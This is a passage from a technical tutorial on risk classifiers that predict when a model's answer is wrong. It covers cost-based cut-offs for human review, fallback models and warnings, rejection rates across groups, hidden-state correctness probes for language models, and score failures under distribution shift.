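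| Deliver the answer with a warning | W + (1 − d)pE | p > W/(dE) |

Here A is the cost of giving no answer, h is the reviewer's error rate, F is the cost of running the fallback model, and f is that model's error rate. W is the cost of a warning, including the time users spend checking correct answers, and d is the share of wrong answers that users catch because of the warning. The system should choose the available response with the lowest average cost.

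Abstaining is a minor inconvenience when the user can easily try again, such as when a voice assistant asks someone to repeat a sentence. It may be a serious problem when no one else is available to answer. Abstaining also keeps errors out of the system's measured error rate without solving the user's problem, so a system with low selective risk can still serve its users poorly.

#### Human reviewers

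Reviewer errors raise the cut-off. If reviewers in the invented example get 8% of inputs wrong, the cut-off rises from 0.1 to 0.18, and only the top two bands should go to review. The total cost is then 4,900, compared with 5,200 for reviewing the top three.

Reviewers may also make more mistakes on the inputs that the base model finds hard. The smudged digits discussed earlier, for example, are ambiguous to everyone. If reviewers got 55% of the top band wrong, its cut-off would be 0.65. It would then be better to accept the base model's answers in that band, even though they have the highest risk values. The developer should therefore measure reviewers' error rates separately in each band, under working conditions. A test in which reviewers have unlimited time and never see the base model's answer could give a misleadingly low rate.

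Limited capacity has a similar effect. If reviewers who are always right can handle only 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs, they should review the two highest-risk bands, for a total cost of 4,100. The next inputs have a 15% chance of error, so each extra review would cost 1 and save 1.5 on average. Reviewing 1,000 more would therefore save 500 overall, which helps the developer decide whether to hire more reviewers. Even when reviewers have spare time, they should skip inputs with a risk value below 0.1, because reviewing them costs more than it saves on average.

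If reviewers' error rates vary between inputs and review capacity is limited, the team should start with the inputs where p − h is largest. Reviewing these inputs removes the most errors, and they are not always the ones with the highest risk values.

#### Fallback models

A fallback model is usually slower or more expensive than the base model. Whether it is worth using depends on its error rate on the rejected inputs, which may be much higher than its overall error rate if both models tend to fail on the same inputs. Suppose the fallback costs 0.2 per input and has error rates of 40%, 25% and 14% on inputs with risk values of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.15. If each error costs 10, the fallback must lower the chance of error by more than 2 percentage points to be worth running. It is therefore worth using on the top two bands but not on the third, where the reduction is only 1 point. Using it this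 way lowers the total cost from 7,000 to 6,250.

The original risk value estimates the base model's chance of error, so it does not apply to the fallback model's answer. If the system must then decide whether to pass the input to a person, it needs a separate risk classifier trained on the fallback model's errors.

#### Warnings

Users still see the wrong answer when the system attaches a warning, so the warning helps only if they act on it. If a warning costs 0.3 and leads users to catch 40% of the wrong answers, the cut-off is 0.075. In the invented example, the system would attach warnings to the top three bands, and the total cost would be 5,440. Sending the same inputs to reliable reviewers would cost 3,600.

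In this case, only 27% of the answers with a warning would be wrong. Users who see many unnecessary warnings may start to ignore them, which lowers d and raises the best cut-off. A more specific warning, such as "this answer has a 30% chance of being wrong", may help users decide when to check. It requires calibrated risk values, even if the system chose the cut-off only from how the inputs rank by risk.

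### Limits for classes and groups

A single cut-off can reject some classes far more often than others. *SCRIB*, by Lin, Glass and colleagues, gives the example of a system that identifies sleep stages from brain recordings. The light sleep stage N1 is hard to recognise but important to doctors. If the developer requires only a low overall error rate, the system can meet that target by rejecting N1 much more often than the easier stages.

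One method sets a separate error limit for each class. It gives each class its own threshold on the base model's probability and lists every class whose probability reaches that threshold. If the list has more than one class, the method rejects the input and shows the list to a human expert. It searches for the thresholds that cause the fewest rejections on validation data while keeping each class within its error limit. On medical data such as sleep recordings and chest X-rays, the error rates were 35% to 88% closer to their targets than with competing methods.

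Because the true class is unknown when the model is in use, the thresholds must depend on the base model's outputs. A similar approach with a risk classifier would use a different cut-off for each predicted class, and the developer would check the error rate for each true class on labelled data. Lin and colleagues note that, to guarantee the limits, the developer needs another set of labelled samples that was not used to choose the thresholds. Such guarantees are weaker for small classes. For example, with 8 errors among 400 accepted inputs, the observed error rate is 2.0%, but the 95% upper bound on the true rate is 3.6%.

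#### Rejection rates across groups of people

Groups of people can also have different rejection rates, even if the risk values are perfectly calibrated for each group. Suppose that 8,000 inputs in the invented example come from group A and 2,000 from group B, where the base model makes more mistakes:

| Risk value | Inputs from group A | Inputs from group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5,400 | 600 |
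| 0.05 | 1,500 | 500 |
| 0.15 | 600 | 400 |
| 0.30 | 350 | 350 |
| 0.60 | 150 | 150 |

A shared cut-off of 0.1 rejects 14% of group A and 45% of group B. The developer could use different cut-offs to equalise either the rejection rates or the error rates among accepted inputs, but not both:

| Policy | Rejected, A | Rejected, B | Selective risk, A | Selective risk, B | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
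| Same cut-off of 0.1 | 14% | 45% | 1.9% | 2.8% | 3,600 |
| Equal rejection rates | 20% | 20% | 1.6% | 7.6% | 4,250 |
| Equal selective risk | 14% | 62% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 3,770 |

The right policy depends on what happens after a rejection. If a prompt, reliable review follows, rejecting more inputs from group B protects its members from errors. If rejection means a long delay or no service, the higher rejection rate harms them. Equal rejection rates, however, leave many more wrong answers in group B. No choice of cut-off can reduce this conflict, but improving the base model for group B would.

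A risk classifier can also be calibrated overall but wrong for each group, if its risk values are too low for one and too high for the other. A shared cut-off would then accept inputs from the first group that are riskier than intended. The developer should repeat the reliability check for each group and fit a separate correction for any group with enough errors. A small group may only have enough data to fit its own shift b, with the value of a shared across groups.

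## Predicting a language model's wrong answers

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each token, every layer of the network produces a hidden state, a list of numbers (often several thousand) that it passes to the next layer. A risk classifier for a language model usually takes one of these hidden states as input. Most papers call this classifier a correctness probe and train it to predict right answers instead of errors, which leaves the AUROC unchanged.

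In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues trained a head, a small output layer on top of a language model, to predict whether the model knows the answer to a question. They also used a score called P(True), which requires no extra training. It is the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether an answer is right. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues, 2026) cites an AUROC of 0.864 for this early work, measured on a set of general-knowledge questions called TriviaQA. Ostmeier and Axelrod's team reached 0.879 with their own probe, although the two studies used different models and test procedures.

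### Training a correctness probe

The recipe is almost the same as for an image classifier:

```
for each question q with a known answer:
    for i = 1 to k:
        a = an answer sampled from the language model
        y = 1 if the grader marks a as wrong, else 0
        h = the hidden state at a chosen layer and token
        store (q, h, y)

split the samples by question
choose w and b to minimise
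    the mean of bce(w·h + b, y) + a penalty on large w
```

The final classifier is a logistic regression, and a larger network rarely improves on it. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes with binary cross-entropy on 19 kinds of features from five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, using seven question sets. Small neural networks improved predictions from the weaker features but added little with hidden states, and they generally did worse on new datasets. For Qwen3-8B, one of the five models, 128 to 256 labelled answers were enough for a useful AUROC, and more labels improved it only modestly.

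A hidden state usually contains more numbers than that, so a logistic regression without a penalty could fit every training label exactly. However, language models often make many mistakes on hard benchmarks, so errors are less scarce than for the image classifiers described earlier.

#### The grader can be wrong

Language model answers are harder to grade than image labels because a right answer can be worded in many ways. Developers grade them by exact match, word overlap with a reference answer, running tests on code, or asking a second language model to judge. Srey and colleagues compared training labels from a judge model, word overlap, and an automatic measure of factual consistency, and found that the judge's labels gave the highest AUROC. If the same judge also produced the test labels, that may account for part of the advantage. Srey and colleagues warn that their results measure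 agreement with the chosen grading method.

Suppose the grader rejects a share α of right answers and accepts a share β of wrong ones. The probe then learns the chance of a "wrong" grade,

p′ = (1 − β)p + α(1 − p),

instead of the chance of an error, p. If α and β are both 5% and the true error rate is 7%, as in the invented example, the average risk value rises to 11.3%, and about 41% of the error labels are false. Random grading mistakes preserve the ideal ranking, because p′ still rises with p. But if the grader tends to reject long answers, the probe learns to treat length as a sign of error.

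Even exact grading can mark an answer wrong only because it was cut off by the token limit. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) found that only 60.6% of a model's answers to grade-school mathematics problems (the GSM8K dataset) counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that contained a readable result were correct. Many of the original error labels were for answers that had been cut off.

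### When one question gets right and wrong answers

Unlike an image classifier, which always gives the same answer for the same image, a language model usually samples its tokens at random, so it may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. If the risk classifier uses the hidden state from before the answer begins, all k attempts at a question share that hidden state and get the same risk value r. When a fraction m of the attempts are wrong, binary cross-entropy is lowest at r = m, as it is for any group of inputs that share one risk value. The developer can therefore train on the k separate labels or directly on the observed error rate, with the same result.

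For a fixed number B of generated answers, new questions are usually more useful for training than repeated attempts at the same questions. Let V be the variance in error rates between questions that remains after accounting for the probe's predictions, and let W be the variance from sampling one answer. With k attempts at each of B/k questions, the uncertainty in the fitted probe is roughly proportional to (V + W/k) / (B/k) = (kV + W)/B, which grows with k. Repeated attempts make more sense when labelled questions are scarce.

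Testing a predicted rate requires repeated attempts at the same question. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, sampled 100 answers per question. With that many answers, a measured error rate of 30% has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. The paper also shows that single answers test a predicted rate poorly, because even a perfect estimate has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model answers correctly. This error is 0.21 if the model gets a question right 70% of the time.

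### Before, during or after the answer

The developer can read the hidden state at three stages:

| When | What the hidden state can depend on | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | The question | Choosing a model or a computing budget |
| During the reasoning | The question and the reasoning so far | Stopping a bad attempt early |
| After the answer | The question and the finished answer | Accepting, abstaining or choosing between answers |

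A probe whose only input is the question can estimate how often the model answers it incorrectly, but it cannot distinguish correct answers to that question from incorrect ones.

Ostmeier and colleagues compared hidden states with signals from attention heads, the parts of a language model that set how much each earlier token contributes to the current one. A head's weights p₁, p₂, … add up to 1, and the feature is 1 − Σpⱼ². It is 0 when one token gets all the weight and 0.9 when ten tokens share it equally. They averaged this number over a section of the text, such as the answer. They hypothesized that widely spread attention indicates associations the model has not learned firmly, so it should accompany wrong answers.

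The experiments used five models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and logistic regressions trained on up to 30,000 questions per dataset. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, attention features and hidden states performed almost equally well, with average AUROCs of 0.867 and 0.868.

### Controls for length and difficulty

A probe can get a high AUROC just by recognising which questions are hard. This may be enough for a developer who wants to send hard questions to a better model. But if a few visible features of the question predict errors equally well, the developer can use those instead of the hidden states.

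#### Code before generation

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench. The model's first program passed the tests on 40.1% of the tasks. Di Cicco trained a logistic regression to predict success from the hidden state at the last token of the task description, before the model had written any code. Its AUROC averaged 0.881 over 50 random splits of the tasks into 80% for training and 20% for testing. For each split, Di Cicco chose the layer using only the training tasks.

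Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657. To remove its influence, Di Cicco fitted a straight line between prompt length and each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state, then subtracted the fitted values. The hidden-state classifier's AUROC fell only to 0.842. More flexible models given only the prompt length did no better than 0.657, so length explains little of the result.

Task difficulty could explain much more of the probe's performance, but Di Cicco did not compare the probe with LiveCodeBench's easy, medium and hard labels. The published uncertainty of ±0.008 covers only the variation between random splits. The choice of 444 tasks adds a standard error of about 0.017, so a new set of tasks could easily give an AUROC a few hundredths higher or lower.

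#### Reasoning in a looped model

Kirin tested difficulty directly on Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. For each artificial logic problem, the model had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

In the first version of the test, Kirin read the text up to the line with the final answer. This was too late to count as a prediction, because 56% of the readable answers in one set had already stated the correct conclusion in their reasoning. Kirin then read only the first 48 tokens and excluded attempts that had already stated an answer. The table gives the AUROCs for two sets of questions. The question features were prompt length, the number of proof steps, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option was correct.

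| Inputs | First set (599 questions) | Second set (1,164 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.515 | 0.530 |
| Token confidence and question features | – | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.758 | 0.683 |
| All of these | – | 0.734 |

On the first set, hidden states appear to predict wrong answers far better than token confidence, the probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote. On the second set, they show no clear advantage over a baseline that uses facts about the question. Adding hidden states to this baseline raises its score by 0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. The baseline is stricter than one a real system could use, because it relies on knowing which option is correct.

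Kirin also found a problem with how earlier versions of the analysis combined the inputs. Compressing the 24,576 hidden-state numbers together with a handful of simple features left the simple features with almost no weight, so the combined model behaved as if they were missing. Compressing only the hidden states and adding the simple features afterwards solved the problem.

#### Right and wrong answers to the same question

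Comparing a right and a wrong attempt at the same question holds difficulty fixed. On the second set, Kirin's probe scored the right answer better in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, compared with 52% for token confidence and question features. The hidden states therefore contained information about the attempt as well as the question.

The probe was probably detecting haste. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the wrong attempt stated its answer earlier than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of these pairs correctly but only 52% of the others. The text contained the same information, since a separate language model that read the same 48 tokens reached 0.719, close to the probe's 0.740. The probe ranked only 53% of pairs correctly on GSM8K and 57% on a related model, and both results are compatible with chance.

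#### Other shortcuts

All samples from a question need to be in the same split, because a probe can otherwise memorize which questions were hard. Kirin reports that an earlier paper on the same model had inflated results because it put samples built from the same item in both the training and the test data.

A probe can also do well by recognising recent dates if a benchmark combines easy questions about older facts with questions about events after the model's training ended. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes benchmarks with this problem. It adds questions about obscure older facts that the model still gets wrong, and compares each probe with a logistic regression on the question's year, subject, length and keywords.

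When a model reasons at length, features of its text can predict wrong answers almost as well as its hidden states do. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied two Qwen3 models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They used binary cross-entropy to train a probe, a small transformer that reads the hidden states of successive reasoning steps, and labeled every step with the final result. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's advantage was real but smaller than the 0.05 they had required in advance.

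### Stated confidence and agreement between answers

A developer can also ask the language model how confident it is, but small models answer this badly. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier results in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters nearly always stated close to maximum confidence. It also notes that probes reached AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on the same questions, while stated confidence was near chance. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.655 in Ostmeier and colleagues' tests.

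Stated confidence can also be badly calibrated. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model that forecasts events was right 70% of the time when it stated a probability of 0.93, and 44% of the time when it stated 0.75. A probe on the model's hidden states had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities.

Yang and colleagues made a fairer comparison, because they also corrected the stated confidence with isotonic regression on training labels. The probe predictions, the stated confidence and P(True) were all based on the question alone, before the model answered. The table shows the squared error (lower is better) against the true rate of right answers, averaged over their seven datasets, which covered facts, mathematics and exams.

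| Method | Olmo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.184 | 0.238 | 0.085 |
| Stated confidence, corrected | 0.098 | 0.099 | 0.053 |
| P(True), corrected | 0.099 | 0.087 | 0.072 |
| Probe | 0.073 | 0.078 | 0.073 |

Much of the raw gap between the probe and stated confidence came from calibration error, which a few labels can correct. After correction, the probe still did better for two models, but stated confidence was clearly better for gpt-oss-20b, the largest of the three. Corrected stated confidence is therefore worth testing before building a probe, especially for models whose hidden states are inaccessible. However, asking for a confidence uses extra tokens, while running the probe takes less compute than generating a single token.

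Agreement between several answers is a harder baseline to beat. Kirin tested a baseline that used the number of other samples that agreed with an answer, along with the answer's length, token confidence and question features. Adding the early probe made no measurable difference, changing the area under the risk-coverage curve by −0.0004 on the logic problems and +0.0004 on GSM8K. The probe did carry some separate information, since it ranked errors with an AUROC of 0.69 among the 1,855 answers on which all the samples agreed. But only 36 of those answers were wrong, which left little room for improvement.

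Measuring agreement requires generating several complete answers, so a probe is still attractive when computation is limited. Srey and colleagues took probes trained on short questions and tested them on individual claims in longer texts about people, places, films and other subjects. Overall, the best probes performed about as well as the best methods that required no training, including some that sampled five answers. The probes were among the strongest methods for Qwen3-8B, but for Gemma and Llama models they were often no better than simpler scores.

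### Transfer to other questions and models

Most of the AUROCs above come from test questions that resemble the training questions. When Ostmeier and colleagues tested a hidden-state probe on a different dataset, its average AUROC was 0.739, compared with 0.868 on data like its training data. The plain average of the attention features, which requires no training, reached 0.736. Ostmeier and colleagues also report that hidden states lost 0.299 on the different dataset, but the probe's two averages differ by only 0.129, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

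Other studies find a similar loss. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) moved probes on judge models between GSM8K and a harder mathematics dataset, and AUROC fell in all six tests, by 0.040 to 0.270. In five of them, the judge's own probability of "yes" did better than the transferred probe. The tests also changed the numerical precision and the length limit, so the new dataset may not explain the whole loss. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) concludes that probes largely fail to generalise, although the best ones for a Llama model kept a prediction rejection ratio of 0.46 to 0.59 on new datasets similar to the training data.

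How well a risk classifier works depends heavily on the kind of task. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses a second language model to read a text and detect unsupported statements, so it can check a model whose internals are secret. When probes were trained on one dataset and tested on another, they reached AUROCs of 0.837 to 0.943 for question answering but only 0.643 to 0.704 for summaries, even though the training data included summaries.

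A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes to recognise true statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In some early layers of a Llama model, the probes were almost perfect on such statements but had an AUROC near 0 on sentences containing "not", which means they scored the false sentence higher in nearly every pair of a true and a false one. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of sentence. These probes judged statements given to the model, not its own answers, but the results show that a high test score can depend on the form of a sentence.

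A probe trained on one model can sometimes work on closely related models without retraining. Kirin trained probes to pick the best of several finished answers, and on two sister models their accuracy was within 0.028 of that of probes trained on those models. However, the same kind of probe failed to predict which of the model's own answers were right, with an AUROC of 0.35 to 0.48 in a small test of 16 questions.

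For a new kind of question, the developer should collect at least a small labelled test set. Srey and colleagues found that less detailed features, such as the model's ten highest output probabilities, lost less performance in transfer than raw hidden states did. These simpler features could serve as a starting point until there are enough labels to train a new probe.

### Answer, abstain, retry or hand over

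A system can give the model's answer when the risk is below the chosen cut-off. Above it, the best action depends on why the model is likely to fail.

| Action | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Answer | The risk value is low |
| Abstain | The risk value is high and no better source is available |
| Retry | The model gets the question right on some attempts, and the system can recognise a right answer |
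| Use a stronger model | The base model rarely gets the question right, but the stronger model often does |

Abstaining is the use of the classifier with the most direct support. In Kirin's logic problems, accepting the 70% of answers that a probe scored best gave 92.6% accuracy, compared with 88.4% when the scores used only visible features such as length and token confidence. The probe used the whole reasoning, including any stated conclusion, which is reasonable for deciding whether to release a finished answer.

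#### When another attempt helps

Retrying is different, because it can help with one question and not with another that has the same risk value. The 700 inputs at 0.30 in the invented table could each have a 30% chance of error, or they could be a mix of 210 that the model always gets wrong and 490 that it always gets right. If the system can recognise a right answer, for example by running tests on code, retrying each wrong answer once fixes 147 of the 210 errors on average in the first case and none in the second. Without such a check, replacing every answer with a new one leaves 210 errors on average in both cases.

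Voting is one way to choose between attempts. Suppose each question has only two possible answers and the model makes three independent attempts. If each attempt has a 30% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 21.6% of the time, so voting would reduce the 210 errors to about 151. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 64.8% of the time, so voting would raise the errors in the top band from 180 to about 194.

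Subhnil and colleagues continued wrong reasoning many times from different points to see whether the model could still reach the right answer. They found three cases: problems the model almost never solved, attempts that stayed recoverable throughout, and attempts that one step made unrecoverable. Repeated sampling can show which case applies, but an ordinary probe may not.

At a cut-off of 0.5, the probe for the 8-billion-parameter model missed 47% of the wrong attempts that stayed recoverable and 81% of those that one step had ruined. Errors that another attempt might fix were therefore overrepresented among those it flagged. But a probe with different training targets and other design changes rated the ruined attempts as riskier than the recoverable ones, so a high risk value alone is not good evidence that a retry will help.

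Going back to the step before the mistake is even harder. Subhnil and colleagues trained probes to find the step that made an attempt fail. For the smaller model, none of the probes from ten training runs beat a rule that always guessed the step a fixed fraction of the way through the reasoning.

Predicting errors accurately may not help a model fix them. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) trained a probe to predict the rate of right answers from partly finished reasoning. When the predicted rate was low, the model asked a question, usually answered by another copy of itself, and rewrote the current step. The probe was fairly well calibrated, but the interventions were as likely to spoil right answers as to correct wrong ones. Di Cicco's model also received error messages for its code, but fixed only 20 of 266 failed programs within four further attempts.

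#### Spending more computation or changing models

A predicted error rate can also guide how many attempts to make at each question. If a question has error rate m, at least one of k independent attempts is right with probability 1 − mᵏ. Yang and colleagues used their probe to divide a fixed total of attempts among mathematics problems, which solved more problems than dividing the attempts equally. Using the model's stated confidence instead of the probe worked about as well.

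They suggest using the same kind of score to choose between models but do not test this. If the system reads the score before the base model answers, it avoids generating base-model answers to questions it will hand to a stronger model, though the saving may be small. Suppose the base model uses 1 unit of compute per answer, the stronger model uses 10, and the system hands over 10% of questions. Deciding before the base model answers uses an average of 1.9 units per question, and deciding afterwards uses 2.0. Deciding afterwards lets the system use the finished answer as evidence, which may be worth the extra 0.1 units unless the user cannot wait.

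## How risk scores fail on unfamiliar inputs and after deployment

Binary cross-entropy constrains the risk value only near the training samples, and elsewhere the value depends on how the classifier extrapolates.

### Far from the training data

Suppose a risk classifier has only one input, the brightness x of a photograph, and the base model makes more mistakes on dark photographs. The training photographs have brightness between 1 and 5, and training produces the logit z = 0.4 − x.

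| Brightness | Logit | Risk value | Training photographs nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.35 | yes |
| 3 | −2.6 | 0.07 | yes |
| 5 | −4.6 | 0.01 | yes |
| 10 | −9.6 | 0.00007 | no |

A photograph with a brightness of 10 is almost entirely white, and the base model may get nearly all such photographs wrong. But the risk classifier gives it only a 1 in 15,000 chance of error. Another classifier, whose logit starts to rise once brightness exceeds 5, would have exactly the same loss on the training photographs and on held-out photographs from the same source, so an ordinary test cannot show which classifier is right.

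Deep networks can also give extreme risk scores to inputs far from their training data. Many use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so the whole network is piecewise linear. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) notes that an input multiplied by a growing factor t eventually stays within one linear piece. The logit then has the form αt + β, so the risk score approaches 0 or 1 as t grows, unless α is zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, show that such networks almost always become highly confident far from their training data. A mistaken high risk score leads at most to an unnecessary review, but a mistaken low score makes the system accept a wrong answer.

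Pixel values have a limited range, so an image cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data. For images, Hein and colleagues propose a training method that enforces low confidence far from the data, and report that it works without raising the test error. The 2023 paper instead adds an extra class whose probability dominates far from the data. A risk classifier could have a similar third output for unfamiliar inputs.

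### Three kinds of change

*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) distinguishes covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same, from concept shift, where that relation changes. A risk classifier's performance also depends on whether the training data contained the inputs that have become more common.

The invented table can show each change separately, using the cut-off of 0.1:

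- More known hard inputs: a camera now also runs at night. The bands hold 4,000, 2,000, 1,500, 1,500 and 1,000 inputs, from safest to riskiest, with the same error rate in each band as before.
- A new kind of input: 1,000 inputs from a new source join the original 10,000. The base model gets 80% of them wrong, and the risk classifier gives them all 0.05.
- Changed labels: the inputs stay the same, but a new labelling rule makes 500 formerly right answers in the safest band wrong.

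| Situation | Error rate | AUROC | Coverage | Selective risk | Calibration by band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 7.0% | 0.867 | 80% | 2.0% | exact |
| More known hard inputs | 14.2% | 0.865 | 60% | 2.3% | exact |
| A new kind of input | 13.6% | 0.797 | 82% | 10.7% | 30% errors in the 0.05 band |
| Changed labels | 12.0% | 0.632 | 80% | 8.3% | 9.3% errors in the 0.01 band |

The error rate roughly doubles in the first case, but the risk values remain correct, so the system needs more reviewers and can keep the same risk classifier. The earlier correction for a changed error rate would wrongly raise the risk value of 0.30 to about 0.48, even though the model still gets 30% of those inputs wrong. That correction assumes that errors have become more common but that errors and right answers each look the same as before.

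Calibration can fail even on familiar inputs if their proportions change and the risk classifier cannot tell the difficult ones from the easy ones. Suppose the 700 inputs scored 0.30 are 210 photographs of a dog breed that the base model always gets wrong and 490 of breeds that it always gets right. If the number of photographs of the difficult breed doubles, the error rate among inputs scored 0.30 rises from 30% to 46%.

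Both the ranking and the calibration of risk scores can fail on a new kind of input, because the scores are extrapolated. Luo and colleagues' steep slope classifier accepted most adversarial images, and the base model was wrong on nearly all of those. Changed labels can be just as harmful, and no detector that uses only inputs can detect them. But if a change raises the chance of error by a similar factor everywhere, the ranking still holds and recalibration is enough.

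Some trained risk classifiers withstand moderate shifts. *Legible Failures* (2026) tests a frozen probe for cases where a language model connects a fact in its prompt to the wrong entity. In all six models, the probe kept its advantage over the model's own confidence when the test used new vocabulary, new distracting text, or more interference. With two of these changes at once, it kept the advantage in five of the six. These shifts were variations on one designed task, so they were milder than the move to a new dataset that hurt the language-model probes described earlier.

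### Training on corrupted and unfamiliar inputs

The simplest remedy is to add examples of the expected problems to the risk classifier's training data. If the developer blurs a labelled photograph, its correct label usually stays the same, so comparing the base model's answer with that label shows whether the model made an error. Marking every corrupted input as an error would be a mistake, because the base model may still get many of them right, as it did with the abnormality module's speech noise.

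Inputs with no right answer, which are labeled 1, can raise the risk values of ordinary inputs. Suppose the developer adds 200 such outliers that the risk classifier cannot distinguish from the 2,000 inputs with a risk value of 0.05. The combined group contains 300 positives among 2,200 samples, so its risk value rises to 0.14, above the cut-off of 0.1. If outliers are rare in use, reviewers then check 2,000 ordinary inputs to catch about 100 errors. At the earlier costs of 1 per review and 10 per error, reviewing these inputs costs 2,000, while accepting them would cost about 1,000.

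Experiments found a similar conflict with outlier exposure, a related method that trains the base model to spread its probability evenly over the classes on outliers. *Open-world machine learning* (2024) reports that this helps a model recognise new kinds of outlier but often makes errors on the known classes harder to detect. *OpenMix* (2023) measured a lower AUROC for detecting errors on the known classes after outlier exposure, and found that the base model had become underconfident on images it classified correctly. Training a separate risk classifier on outliers would leave the base model unchanged, but the classifier's single output would still have to flag both outliers and errors on the known classes.

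### Using a separate score for unfamiliar inputs

A system can instead keep the risk value for ordinary errors and add a second score for unfamiliar inputs. Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive the best way to combine the two. Let P_in(x) and P_out(x) be the densities of an input among ordinary inputs and outliers. Rejecting an ordinary input costs c_in, accepting an outlier costs c_out, and accepting a wrong answer on an ordinary input costs 1 − c_in − c_out. These costs also reflect how common outliers are. For a fixed base model with risk value r, rejection is cheaper when

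(1 − c_in − c_out) · r + c_out · P_out(x)/P_in(x) > c_in.

If c_in is 0.08 and c_out is 0.12, the cut-off for the risk value becomes 0.1 − 0.15 · P_out(x)/P_in(x). The cut-off is 0.1 for an input that could not be an outlier and 0.04 when the density ratio is 0.4. Once the ratio exceeds two-thirds, the system should reject the input regardless of its risk value.

Softmax confidence alone is not enough to apply this rule. In an earlier version of the paper, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) show that it can even be higher for an input that probably belongs to a new class than for one that probably belongs to a known class. Suppose a base model knows only cats and dogs. A picture with an 88% probability of being a fox, 11% of being a cat and 1% of being a dog gets a confidence of 0.11/0.12, or 92%, because softmax divides by the total for the known classes. A picture with a 55% probability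 of being a cat, 40% of being a dog and 5% of being a fox gets only 58%. A risk classifier trained without foxes would have the same problem.

#### Estimating the density ratio

The density ratio is hard to estimate. One method trains another sigmoid output with binary cross-entropy to separate known ordinary inputs from unlabelled inputs collected in use. The collected inputs are a mixture, of which a share m is ordinary. If D is the density in this mixture divided by the density among ordinary inputs, then

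P_out(x)/P_in(x) = (D(x) − m) / (1 − m).

On inputs that are certainly ordinary, P_out is zero and D equals m, so the developer can estimate m by averaging D over such inputs. If m is 0.9 and D is 1.5 for some input, its density ratio is 6.

Narasimhan and colleagues tested this method with CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data, along with a version that needs no outliers for training and uses an existing score based on the base model's features. Half of the test images were outliers. The table gives the area under a risk-coverage curve, where lower is better. The curve counts an accepted outlier as three times as bad as an accepted error.

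| Outliers in the test | Softmax confidence | Combined rule, no outliers in training | Combined rule, trained on random images | Combined rule, trained on the same kind of outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.307 | 0.205 | 0.289 | 0.221 |
| Places | 0.338 | 0.324 | 0.305 | 0.199 |
| LSUN scenes | 0.323 | 0.240 | 0.243 | 0.209 |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 0.388 | 0.321 | 0.187 | 0.215 |
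| Textures | 0.344 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.218 |

All three versions beat softmax confidence in every row. Training on the same kind of outlier that appeared in the test usually helped most, even though outliers made up only 10% of the collected images in that experiment, compared with 90% in the experiment with random images. The benefit was uneven when the test outliers differed from the training outliers. A developer who can collect inputs from the deployed system should therefore prefer them to a general collection of odd images.

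The combined rule's performance also depends on the quality of the outlier score. On ImageNet, with no outliers in training, the rule beat softmax confidence on five of eight kinds of outlier and lost on three. When the feature-based score was replaced with a simpler one, the size of the feature vector, the rule did worse than softmax confidence on all eight.

### RED

Qiu and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, take a different approach, with an error detector that also estimates its own uncertainty. Their detector, RED, starts from softmax confidence and learns a correction:

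1. Give each training sample the target 1 if the base model was right and 0 if it was wrong.
2. Subtract the softmax confidence from the target to get a residual.
3. Fit a Gaussian process, a model that predicts from similar samples and becomes less certain when there are few of them. Similarity depends on both the input and the base model's softmax outputs.
4. For a new input, add the predicted residual to the softmax confidence, and report the variance of the prediction.

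For example, if the softmax confidence is 0.90 but the base model was right on only 70% of similar samples, the predicted residual is about −0.20 and the corrected confidence is 0.70. Far from all training samples, the predicted residual returns to zero, so the score falls back to the softmax confidence. This prevents arbitrary corrections, but the softmax confidence may be far too high there, so the variance is needed to detect that the input is unfamiliar.

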